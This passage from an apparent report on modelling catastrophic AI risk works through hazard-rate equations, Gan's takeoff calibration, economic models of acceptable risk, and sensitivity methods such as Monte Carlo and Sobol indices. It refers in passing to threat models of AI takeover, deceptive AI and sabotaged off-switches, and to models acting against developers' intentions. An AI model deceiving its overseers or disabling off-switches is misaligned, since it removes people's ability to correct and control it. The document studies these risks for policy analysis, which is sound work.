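Beyond the capability and adoption curves, the single product needs only two numbers, λmax and M. The sum needs four for each pathway, so the example above has 12. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps pathways for six kinds of catastrophe, including environmental and geopolitical ones. Even with one term for each kind, a modeller would have to choose 24 numbers.

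The number of possible links between parameters grows even faster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 form 45. By the same count, 12 form 66 and 24 form 276. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But estimating these links can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

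Some of the workshop's participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with such poor data, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several imperfect models side by side. Models that give different estimates of the risk can still be useful if they rank policies in the same order. The formulas here rank halving capability and halving adoption differently. The two policies are equally effective under the product, but halving capability lowers the risk more under the sum, and halving adoption lowers it more under the minimum. Either policy would lower the risk substantially under all three formulas, but a regulator who had to choose one would need to know which pathways matter most.

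Another option is to average the models' results. Weather forecasters do this by giving more weight to models with a better record. Nobody can score models of AI catastrophe this way, so the weights would be a matter of judgment too.

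## How do published models turn capability and safety work into a probability?

The published model closest to the compound risk model is Gan's, which gives a hazard rate for each month of an AI takeoff. Its headline figure, a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, is an input that forecasters chose by judgment, and Gan worked out which hazard rates would add up to it. Anyone who accepts that figure can use the model to compare policies. Growth economists have instead built models to work out how much risk would be worth accepting.

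### A takeoff in four equations

Gan models the takeoff in the AI Futures Project's example. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts, and t counts the months. Computing power, K, grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ · 2^(t/6)

It doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over an 18-month takeoff. At full speed, meaning without regulation, the AI company allocates 50 percent of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

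Capability grows faster with more computing power and with better AI to do the research:

dF/dt = θ · 10^F · √(xK)

Here x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. Because of the square root, four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research. The factor 10^F means that AI at the end of the takeoff does research ten times as fast as AI at the start, on the same chips. Together, these effects speed up research 28-fold over the 18 months (10 × √8).

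Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero. At the usual 5 percent share of computing power, it grows at a constant rate:

dS/dt = σ = 0.086 a month

A larger share speeds this up, with diminishing returns. The hazard rate then depends on capability, the pace of progress and safety knowledge:

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The function h(F) is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F. The function k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by dF/dt turns it into a monthly rate. The factor e^(−S) is the share of both dangers left after safety work.

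The table follows the full-speed path, with values calculated from these equations and Gan's parameters.

| Month | Computing power | Capability, F | Hazard left after safety work | Hazard rate, per month | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.010 | 4% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.29 | 36% | 0.035 | 15% |
| 15 | 5.7 | 0.49 | 27% | 0.10 | 29% |
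| 17 | 7.1 | 0.75 | 23% | 0.37 | 52% |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 21% | 1.20 | 75% |

Capability takes 15 months to get halfway to its final level and covers the rest in three months. Almost half of the cumulative hazard falls in the last month. By then safety research has removed nearly four fifths of the danger, but the danger has grown much faster than safety knowledge. Without that knowledge, the final hazard rate would be 5.6 per month.

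### State hazard and step hazard

Gan takes the distinction between the two terms in the brackets from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard, h(F), builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model keeps getting new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard, k(F), builds up with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model.

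Suppose a company wants to raise capability by 0.1. The state hazard is 0.02 a month, the step hazard is 1 per unit of capability, and there is no safety knowledge. If the company takes one month, state hazard adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard and step hazard adds 0.1. If it takes two months, state hazard adds 0.04 and step hazard still adds 0.1, so slowing down raises the total from 0.12 to 0.14.

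The same holds for the whole takeoff. Without safety knowledge or pauses, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) / (dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

with both integrals running from F = 0 to F = 1. The pace of progress, dF/dt, appears only in the state-hazard integral. Halving the pace everywhere doubles that integral and leaves the step-hazard integral unchanged.

Slowing down steadily therefore makes the takeoff more dangerous unless people learn something useful in the extra time. At the start of Gan's scenario, a one-month pause adds only about 0.002 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous, and the month's safety research removes about 0.12 of the hazard still ahead. From month 15.9, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the existing model is dangerous by then and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

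The AI Futures Project has suggested requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A similar rule in Gan's scenario lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. If researchers learned nothing from safety work and a full-speed takeoff still carried a 75 percent risk, the rule would raise the risk to about 80 percent.

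A pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves faster through the most dangerous levels and spends less time at each. In the same scenario without learning, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk to about 70 percent. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed. If it rose with the square of speed, doubling the speed would quadruple the step hazard per month and halve the number of months, so the total step hazard would double.

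Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distinguish between risk from time and risk from progress, but they favour speed more, because standing still may not be safe either. For example, if a dangerous stage of technology carries a hazard of 2 percent a year, getting through it in ten years gives a cumulative hazard of 0.2, while five years gives 0.1. The risk from progress itself is the same either way.

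In their model, wealth also improves safety, and faster progress brings wealth sooner. Gan instead models safety as the result of months of research, so faster progress leaves less time to achieve it. Whether slowing down is wise therefore depends largely on whether safety improves more with time or with progress.

### From 75 percent to a hazard curve

Gan starts the calibration from the total, a 75 percent risk, which is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386.

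The next step is to divide that hazard among levels of capability. Gan assumes that the hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially along the full-speed path and that three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range. If the hazard per unit grows by a factor r over each half of the range, the upper half contains r times as much hazard as the lower half, or r/(1 + r) of the total. That share is three quarters when r is 3, so the hazard per unit of capability is 3 × 3 = 9 times as high at the end of the range as at the start.

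To get a monthly rate, Gan multiplies this by the pace of progress, which rises 28-fold. The hazard rate therefore rises about 255-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. Most of that increase comes from the assumed acceleration of research, which is also why three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

The safety yield, σ, comes from another judgment by the AI Futures Project, that regulation could lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. That is a fall in the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. Gan represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual rate and computing power standing still. The company then follows the full-speed path. The yield has to satisfy

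h(0) · (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 · e^(−12σ) = 0.511

The term with h(0), where h(0) is 0.00235 a month, gives the danger of keeping the first model for a year, which is only 0.018. The other term gives the danger of the takeoff after a year of learning. Solving for σ gives 0.0861, so each month of safety research removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3 percent, of all later hazard, and a year of it removes 64 percent.

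A different yield would not change the 75 percent, because Gan chooses h and k to offset whatever knowledge the company gains at full speed. A higher yield in the calibration therefore implies that AI was more dangerous to begin with. The yield affects the results only when a policy changes the amount of safety research or the time available for it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Agreements Have a Clock* label each input as a target from the AI Futures Project, an assumption or a fitted value. The main ones are:

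| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Risk under regulation | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Form of the regulation | 12-month pause | Assumed |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | 75% of the total | Assumed |
| State hazard as a share of the total | 50% | Assumed |
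| Doubling time of computing power | 6 months | Assumed |
| Speed-up of research from better AI | 10-fold | Assumed |
| Safety yield | 8.3% a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Hazard scale | 0.38 per unit of capability at the start | Fitted to the 75% |

The doubling time has some support in data. Gan cites research showing that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But no record of past catastrophes or measured accident rates supports the hazard figures, so "fitted" here means that the parameters reproduce someone's judgment.

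### The judgments behind the curve

Both judgments come from the worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project blog post from August 5, 2026. The subtitle describes the post's proposals as tentative, and its five authors had spent "the better part of a week" on them. Gan acknowledges this and describes the results as a scenario that follows from the example, not as estimates.

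The regulation in the post caps each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, rather than imposing a pause. The AI Futures Project expects a cap to encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. Some of the fall to 40 percent might therefore come from these algorithms, but Gan's calibration attributes all of it to a year of ordinary safety research. If the same fall had required a two-year pause, the yield would be 4.4 percent a month instead of 8.3.

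With the higher yield, Gan finds that a one-year delay could cut the risk from 75 to 2 percent. The company would first put all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, which makes learning 2.7 times as fast as usual. Its computing power would have quadrupled by then, so it could repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of that power instead of half and keep the rest on safety. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose about 13 percent of the value of their services over five years.

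People at the AI Futures Project seem to doubt that a one-year delay would be enough. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power away from capability research from January 2027. They estimate that a 15 percent cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response to the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

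These statements are hard to reconcile with Gan's 2 percent. Larsen and Dean's proposal is much weaker than a year devoted entirely to safety, so it isn't a direct test of the model. But even if a one-year delay left a 50 percent risk rather than 40, the same calibration would give a yield of 5.8 percent a month.

The 40 percent figure also looks less reliable than it did in August. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the project's own blog, criticises a closely related policy that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on controversial judgments while facing strong pressure to let development continue, so they would probably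 approve some dangerous models.

### The same hazard in other settings

Gan's companion papers keep the hazard equation but change the decision being modelled. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats the speed of the takeoff as the result of a race in which each company gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the losses from a catastrophe. The paper sets the strength of competition so that three racing companies finish in 18 months. If they agreed on the research share that was best for them jointly, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 4 percent. Most of that benefit comes from the extra time for safety knowledge to grow, so it depends on the same 8.3 percent yield.

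Another of Gan's papers compares taking computing power for additional safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when AI reaches each level of capability. It lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent when there is a limit on how much service customers can lose and most of the extra safety work happens early in the takeoff. Taking it from capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it prolongs exposure to state hazard and delays improvements for customers.

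Growing computing power makes a pause agreed between two countries harder to maintain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly broke the agreement at once. After two years of pausing, it would need less than six months because it would have more computing power. The hazard during the pause still keeps falling as safety knowledge grows.

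### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) analyzes when AI progress should stop. In a simple example in the style of that paper, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year for as long as people use it. People start out valuing a year of life at six times a year's consumption. They should stop using AI when the benefit of another year's growth no longer exceeds the expected loss of life.

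If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, and the best time to stop is after 40 years, when the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 percent. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, the best time to stop is after four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is 4 percent. The hazard rate is the same in both cases, so the acceptable probability differs only because people value the extra consumption differently.

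The economists Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They start with a tree of conditional probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over key decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the beginning (p₃), and that good initial goals later prove wrong and impossible to correct (p₄). The probability of doom is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

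Setting all four branch probabilities to 0.5 gives 19 percent. These values are only illustrative, because Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the individual branches.

For danger that builds up after a takeover, they use a hazard rate that rises with consumption, c. They justify this by the side effects of rapid growth, such as pollution, new weapons and people's loss of purpose. One version rises with the logarithm of consumption:

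λ = ε · ln c

If consumption grows exponentially, this hazard rises by the same amount every year and never stops rising. The other version levels off at m̄:

λ = m̄(1 − e^(−ζ(c − 1)))

Here ζ sets how quickly the hazard approaches its ceiling. Extinction is eventually certain under both versions.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the most danger that a planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth. The table gives their results if AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year.

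| Kind of risk | Most the planner accepts, risk aversion 1 | Most the planner accepts, risk aversion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a fixed date | After 42 years | After 196 years |
| Hazard that levels off | m̄ = 1.65% a year | m̄ = 0.009% a year |
| Hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption | ε = 0.00087 | ε too close to zero to calculate |

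For immediate extinction with a risk aversion of 1.5, the paper's text gives 0.0028 percent, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.

An annual hazard of 1.65 percent gives a risk of about 81 percent over a century, while a hazard of 0.009 percent gives a risk of less than 1 percent. Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion above 1, which fits most studies of individuals, and conclude that society should accept almost no existential risk. When risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling however much people consume, so faster growth can add only a limited benefit.

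How much more utility people can gain depends on how much they already consume. The paper's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times c = 1, which represents bare subsistence. At today's level and a risk aversion of 1.5, people already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility. But 47,000 looks more like dollars per person than a multiple of subsistence. If people instead consumed 50 times the subsistence level, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction would be about 9 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

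The starting level also affects the shape of the hazard, and in these calculations much of the danger that is meant to grow over time is present from the start. With the paper's value of ζ, the version that levels off begins at 90 percent of its ceiling, so the hazard is close to constant. The logarithmic version starts at about 0.9 percent a year under a risk aversion of 1, and takes 36 years of 30 percent growth to double.

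### The models side by side

The table also includes Jones's 2025 model of safety spending.

| Model | What drives the hazard | Is it bounded? | Does adoption appear? | How mitigation enters | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Capability and the pace of progress | No fixed limit, but it peaks at 1.20 a month at full speed | No | Safety knowledge multiplies the hazard by e^(−S) | Judgments of the AI Futures Project and assumptions |
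| Growiec and Prettner, logarithmic | Consumption after an AI takeover | No | No, since AI already runs the economy | Absent from the hazard | Solved for the risk a planner would accept |
| Growiec and Prettner, levelling off | Consumption after an AI takeover | Yes, at m̄ | No, since AI already runs the economy | Absent from the hazard | Solved for the risk a planner would accept |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Technology and the share of possible consumption that people keep | No | No | People give up consumption for safety | Theory with illustrative values |
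| Jones (2025) | The arrival of dangerous AI, as a one-off risk | Yes, at the risk without spending | No | Spending removes up to a fixed fraction of the risk | Assumed values, varied in simulations |

The models' percentages measure different things, so comparing them as estimates of the same risk would be a mistake. Gan's 75 percent is an estimate of the risk from unregulated development. The 45 and 0.28 percent in *The Economics of p(doom)* are limits on the risk a planner should tolerate. Someone who accepts both sets of figures would conclude that unregulated development is far too dangerous.

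Gan's capability path also differs from the logistic curve in the compound risk model, because it does not level off and is steepest when it reaches F = 1. The path stops there because F = 1 is a chosen milestone, and Gan counts no hazard after it. If the final model stayed as dangerous as before, state hazard alone would be about 0.6 a month, and total risk would reach about 86 percent a month after the milestone, even if capability stopped growing.

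The missing adoption term matters most for policies that redirect computing power to customers. In Gan's model, customers compete with researchers for chips, but serving more customers does not raise the hazard. The simplest proposal from the AI Futures Project is a temporary pause during which companies could use all their computing power to serve customers. In Gan's equation, such a pause stops step hazard and prolongs state hazard at a fixed level of capability. In the compound risk model, the pause could also spread AI more widely and deeply through the economy, which would raise D(t). The hazard rate could then rise even though no company had built a stronger model.

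## How much does the answer change when a hand-set parameter changes?

The worked example's risk of 15.7 percent over 20 years is calculated from invented inputs. Dividing one of them, the hazard scale λmax, by ten lowers the risk to 1.7 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises the risk to 82 percent. Some other parameters have little effect over 20 years but a large one over eight, so which parameter matters most depends partly on the time horizon.

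### One parameter at a time

The baseline has a λmax of 0.04 a year, mitigation M of 0.5, a capability midpoint in year 8, a capability growth rate of 0.5 a year and an adoption rate of 0.1 a year. Each row of the table changes one of these and keeps the others fixed.

| Change to the baseline | Probability by year 8 | Probability by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| λmax = 0.004 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
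| λmax = 0.4 | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| M = 0 | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| M = 0.9 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Midpoint in year 4 | 3.1% | 18.5% |
| Midpoint in year 12 | 0.2% | 11.6% |
| Capability growth rate = 0.25 | 1.7% | 14.7% |
| Capability growth rate = 1 | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| Adoption rate = 0.05 | 0.7% | 10.8% |
| Adoption rate = 0.2 | 1.8% | 19.4% |

λmax has the largest effect over both periods, partly because its range is so wide. The highest value is 100 times the lowest, while the adoption rate varies only by a factor of four. If λmax also varied by a factor of four, from 0.02 to 0.08, the 20-year risk would run from 8.2 to 29 percent. That is still a wider range than the adoption rate gives, but much narrower than 1.7 to 82. A table like this therefore reflects how unsure the modeller is about each input as well as how strongly the model responds to it.

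The ranking of parameters by their effect on risk also depends on the period. Moving the midpoint of capability growth between year 4 and year 12 changes the risk over 20 years by 7 percentage points, less than changing either mitigation or the adoption rate does. Over the first eight years, the same shift changes the risk by a factor of about 14, more than changing either of the other two does. Capability is close to its ceiling by year 20 with either midpoint, but in year 8 it is at 88 percent of the ceiling with the early midpoint and 12 percent with the late one.

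Faster capability growth raises the 20-year risk slightly but lowers the eight-year risk by more than half. The eight-year risk falls because the midpoint of the capability curve stays in year 8, so a steeper curve has to start lower to pass through the same point. If the modeller kept today's capability fixed, faster growth would raise the risk over both periods.

### Elasticity

The elasticity of the cumulative probability P with respect to the cumulative hazard H is the percentage change in P when H rises by 1 percent. It follows from P = 1 − e^(−H). The slope of P is e^(−H), and multiplying it by H/P turns it into a ratio of percentage changes:

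elasticity = H · e^(−H) / (1 − e^(−H))

The elasticity of the risk P with respect to the hazard H is about 0.92 at the baseline, where H is 0.171, so a 1 percent error in the hazard causes an error of almost 1 percent in the risk. When P is 75 percent, as in Gan's full-speed scenario, the elasticity is only 0.46.

A 1 percent rise in the hazard adds 0.14 percentage points to the baseline risk but 0.35 points to a risk of 75 percent, so the lower elasticity at high risk doesn't make high estimates more reliable. The effect in points is greatest when the hazard H is 1, which corresponds to a risk P of 63 percent.

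H is proportional to λmax, but its sensitivity to M grows as M rises. The elasticity of H with respect to M is −M/(1 − M), which is −1 when M is 0.5 and −9 when M is 0.9. For example, raising M by 1 percent, from 0.9 to 0.909, cuts the remaining hazard from 10 to 9.1 percent of its unmitigated level. A modeller who expects safety work to remove most of the hazard therefore needs to estimate M much more precisely than one who expects it to remove little.

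### Different inputs with the same output

When M is constant, λmax and 1 − M affect the hazard only through their product, which is 0.02 a year in the baseline. A λmax of 0.2 with an M of 0.9 gives the same product, and therefore the same hazard at every date and the same 15.7 percent. We couldn't determine which pair is right even with a perfect record of the hazard rate.

If safety work stopped and M fell to zero, the 20-year risk would rise to 29 percent with the first pair and 82 percent with the second. Two modellers who agree about the risk today can therefore disagree about how much safety work is worth.

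*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a model of AI research. The model's technology level has no natural units, so data can't separately determine each parameter that depends on it. Tadepalli states the results in terms of certain parameter ratios that data can determine. A risk modeller could likewise treat λmax · (1 − M) as a single number, at least until there is separate evidence about how much danger safety work removes.

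When parameters can offset each other, the modeller also has to decide what to hold fixed while changing one of them. Gan considers a case where safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes. If the modeller leaves the danger of each AI model unchanged, the risk at full speed rises from 75 to 93.5 percent. The modeller can instead assume each AI model is less dangerous, so that the risk at full speed stays at the 75 percent that forecasters judged likely.

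The choice can reverse a conclusion about policy. Gan simulates a cap on the monthly hazard, which forces a company to slow down when the danger gets too high. The cap lowers the risk from 93.5 to 88.1 percent under the first option but raises it from 75 to 81.6 percent under the second. Slowing down prolongs exposure to existing models, and the extra time provides less protection when safety research is weak.

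### Averaging over an uncertain parameter

Suppose a modeller thinks that λmax is equally likely to be 0.004, 0.04 or 0.4 a year. These values give risks of 1.7, 15.7 and 82 percent. The modeller should put the chance of a catastrophe at the average of the three, 33 percent, which is about twice the risk from the middle value.

Averaging the three values of λmax before calculating the risk gives a rate of 0.148 a year, which corresponds to a risk of 47 percent. This is too high because P flattens as H grows. The highest λmax raises the average rate in full proportion, but its own probability can't exceed 100 percent.

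The highest value contributes 27 of the 33 percentage points in the average. If the modeller gave the two extreme values a 10 percent chance each and the middle one 80 percent, the average would fall to 21 percent. So the average depends heavily on the weight given to the most alarming case, which usually has the least evidence.

The weights should also change over time. If 20 years passed without a catastrophe, the chance that λmax is 0.4 would fall from a third to about 9 percent, because a world with such a high hazard would probably not have survived. The average hazard rate among surviving worlds can therefore fall even when the hazard in each possible world is rising.

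### Monte Carlo and Sobol indices

When several parameters are uncertain, modellers usually use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each parameter a probability distribution. Then they draw a value from each distribution and calculate the risk, repeating this thousands of times to get a range of risks instead of a single figure.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely a simulation's results vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that variation. They found that many highly cited sensitivity analyses don't properly explore the possible combinations of inputs, often because they change only one input at a time.

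Changing one input at a time leaves most combinations of inputs untested. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the baseline at its centre. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie within a sphere that touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the space.

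The table of single changes above has the same flaw. Its 20-year risks run from 1.7 to 82 percent, but the range widens to 0.2 to 98 percent if λmax, M and the midpoint can all take their extreme values together.

A small example with two inputs has few enough combinations that we can calculate them all instead of running the simulation. The table gives the 20-year risk for three equally likely values of λmax and three equally likely values of M, chosen independently.

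| | M = 0 | M = 0.5 | M = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λmax = 0.004 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| λmax = 0.04 | 29.0% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| λmax = 0.4 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 29.0% | 69.2% |
| Average | 43.0% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 29.0% |

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the results among the inputs. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned that input's true value. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) gives the formula:

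Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

Here y is the result, xᵢ is the input, E is an average over all the other inputs and V is a variance. For λmax, the averages are 1.8, 16.0 and 69.2 percent, as shown in the last column of the table. With the risks written as fractions, the variance of these averages is 0.084, and the variance of all nine results is 0.116. The index for λmax is therefore about 72.5 percent. The same calculation with the bottom row gives 15.5 percent for M.

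The remaining 12 percent comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Raising M from 0 to 0.9 lowers the risk by 3 points when λmax is 0.004, but by 68 points when it is 0.4, so each input's effect depends on the other. The total index, which includes interactions, is 84.5 percent for λmax and 27.5 percent for M. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), an input has no real influence only if its total index, not just its first-order index, is close to zero.

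The indices depend on the output studied. Taking the logarithm of the cumulative hazard H turns the product of λmax and 1 − M into a sum, so their interaction vanishes. With the midpoint also uncertain (year 4, 8 or 12, equally likely), λmax explains 78 percent of the variance in ln H over 20 years, M explains 21 percent and the midpoint 1 percent. Over eight years, the shares are 63, 16 and 21 percent. Better forecasts of when capability will take off would therefore help a short-term planner much more than a long-term one.

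### A Monte Carlo forecast of AI progress

Tadepalli applies both methods to the question of whether AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without any growth in computing power or human staff. In the model, AI has to become able to do more research tasks (capability) and get more work out of the same chips (efficiency). Each must improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses these conditions as two ratios that must both exceed 1.

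At the central estimates, the ratio is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both exceed 1. But when Tadepalli drew the six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence, both ratios exceeded 1 in only 49 percent of draws. A modeller who used only the central values would have predicted an explosion without seeing how close the result was.

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent of the variance. The remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and those five inputs.

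The growth rate of METR's time horizons has a first-order index that rounds to zero, because the rate is known fairly precisely and the capability ratio is above 1 in 85 percent of draws. In this model, measuring time horizons more precisely would hardly change the forecast, but measuring efficiency better would change it a great deal.

The 49 percent figure is the share of draws that meet the conditions for an intelligence explosion, and it depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower of the two ratios in 80 percent of draws.

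In some models, no single input accounts for most of the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies Monte Carlo simulation to nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, based on expert estimates. Using a sensitivity measure that compares whole distributions instead of variances, it finds that all four groups of inputs contribute similarly to the uncertainty. The range of results also widens in almost every model as AI becomes more capable. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, forecasts will be least certain for the years when the hazard is highest.

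### Why a simulation can give a misleadingly narrow range

A barrier model from June 2026 estimates the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It lists six threats, such as deceptive AI and sabotaged off-switches, and gives each a starting probability. Two or three barriers, such as safety audits or alignment techniques, stand between each threat and a loss of control. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the chance that each of its barriers fails, then adds up the six results.

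A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 draws gave a median of 12.8 percent and a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The paper presents this narrow interval as a sign of robustness, but it also cites an expert survey in which estimates for loss-of-control scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 percent.

Much of the interval's narrowness comes from drawing every input independently. With the paper's ranges, each threat's contribution typically varies by about a fifth around its average. When the six contributions vary independently, high draws for some tend to cancel low draws for others, so the total varies by only about 9 percent around its average. If all six rose and fell together, the interval would be roughly 8 to 17 percent.

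Independence is hard to defend here because the same barriers apply to several threats. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power are each a barrier against three of them. If alignment is harder than expected, alignment techniques will probably fail against all three threats at once, but in the simulation they can fail often against one and rarely against another in the same draw.

The input ranges are narrow too. For example, the chance that alignment techniques fail runs only from 35 to 55 percent, and for several barriers, according to the notes, no source gives the figure directly. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust their input ranges when an honest analysis would give an inconveniently wide result. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but the temptation is a good reason to check the ranges before trusting the interval.

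The paper's own sensitivity test produces results outside its interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. Setting all six starting probabilities to their lowest values gives 8.2 percent, and setting them to their highest gives 17.9 percent. If the barriers are also set to their extremes, the same formula gives about 4 to 30 percent. Few people would expect every input to be at its extreme, but the interval also leaves out the results of much milder errors that affect several inputs at once.

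A million draws would estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, but the interval would still depend on the same narrow ranges and the same assumption of independence.

### A result that survives a change in the risk

Some conclusions change very little when the full-speed risk changes. Gan's figure of 75 percent is much higher than most estimates, so Gan reran the scenario with 25, 10 and 5 percent. The main results stayed the same.

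Those results concern a regulator who promises to keep the monthly hazard below a cap and to delay no stage of AI development by more than 12 months. If the productivity of safety research is below 0.57 times the fitted value, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy. At 0.69 times the fitted value, the regulator can keep both under only one policy, which begins with a year of nothing but safety research.

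This is because the bounds depend on the ratio of the final model's state hazard to the cap. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to reduce it by at least that factor. When Gan lowers the overall risk, the hazards and the cap fall in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. The cap is 0.0492 a month when the risk is 75 percent, 0.0102 at 25 percent and 0.0018 at 5 percent.

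This robustness therefore depends on tightening the cap as the danger falls. Gan tightens it because the cap is meant to be as strict as a 12-month delay allows. But a regulator who thought AI was less dangerous might keep the cap at 0.0492. By the same formula, the minimum productivity would then fall from 0.57 to 0.35 at a 25 percent risk and to 0.11 at a 5 percent risk, which would make both promises much easier to keep.

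A regulator can use the bounds to work out how much less productive than expected safety research could be before the promises fail. The bounds don't show whether the expectation was sensible, because the fitted productivity is based on forecasters' judgment.

### Uncertainty about the structure

All these methods vary the numbers in a formula but keep the formula fixed. The choice of formula also affects the answer. For instance, the earlier alternatives to multiplying capability by adoption gave 20-year risks between 11.4 and 21.3 percent. In the dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model, the assumed shape of the curve mattered more than its starting value.

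The form of the mitigation term can matter just as much. Suppose safety knowledge starts at zero and grows by 0.1 a year, so that the fraction of the hazard remaining after t years is e^(−0.1t) rather than a constant half. This barely changes the risk over eight years, which is 1.3 percent compared with 1.2 percent in the baseline, but it nearly halves the risk over 20 years, from 15.7 percent to 8.5 percent.

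People discussed structural assumptions in online forums before the current hazard models appeared. One essay, which used a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, starts from the common approach of treating catastrophe as a chain of steps and multiplying their probabilities, but argues that this ignores timing. If researchers solve the alignment problem before an AI catastrophe would have happened, or another disaster comes first, the AI catastrophe never happens.

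The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if it came, in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060, so using only the medians means the solution always arrives too late. About 20 percent of respondents, however, expected the solution first. Simulating which would happen first lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent, though some of that reduction came from other disasters happening first.

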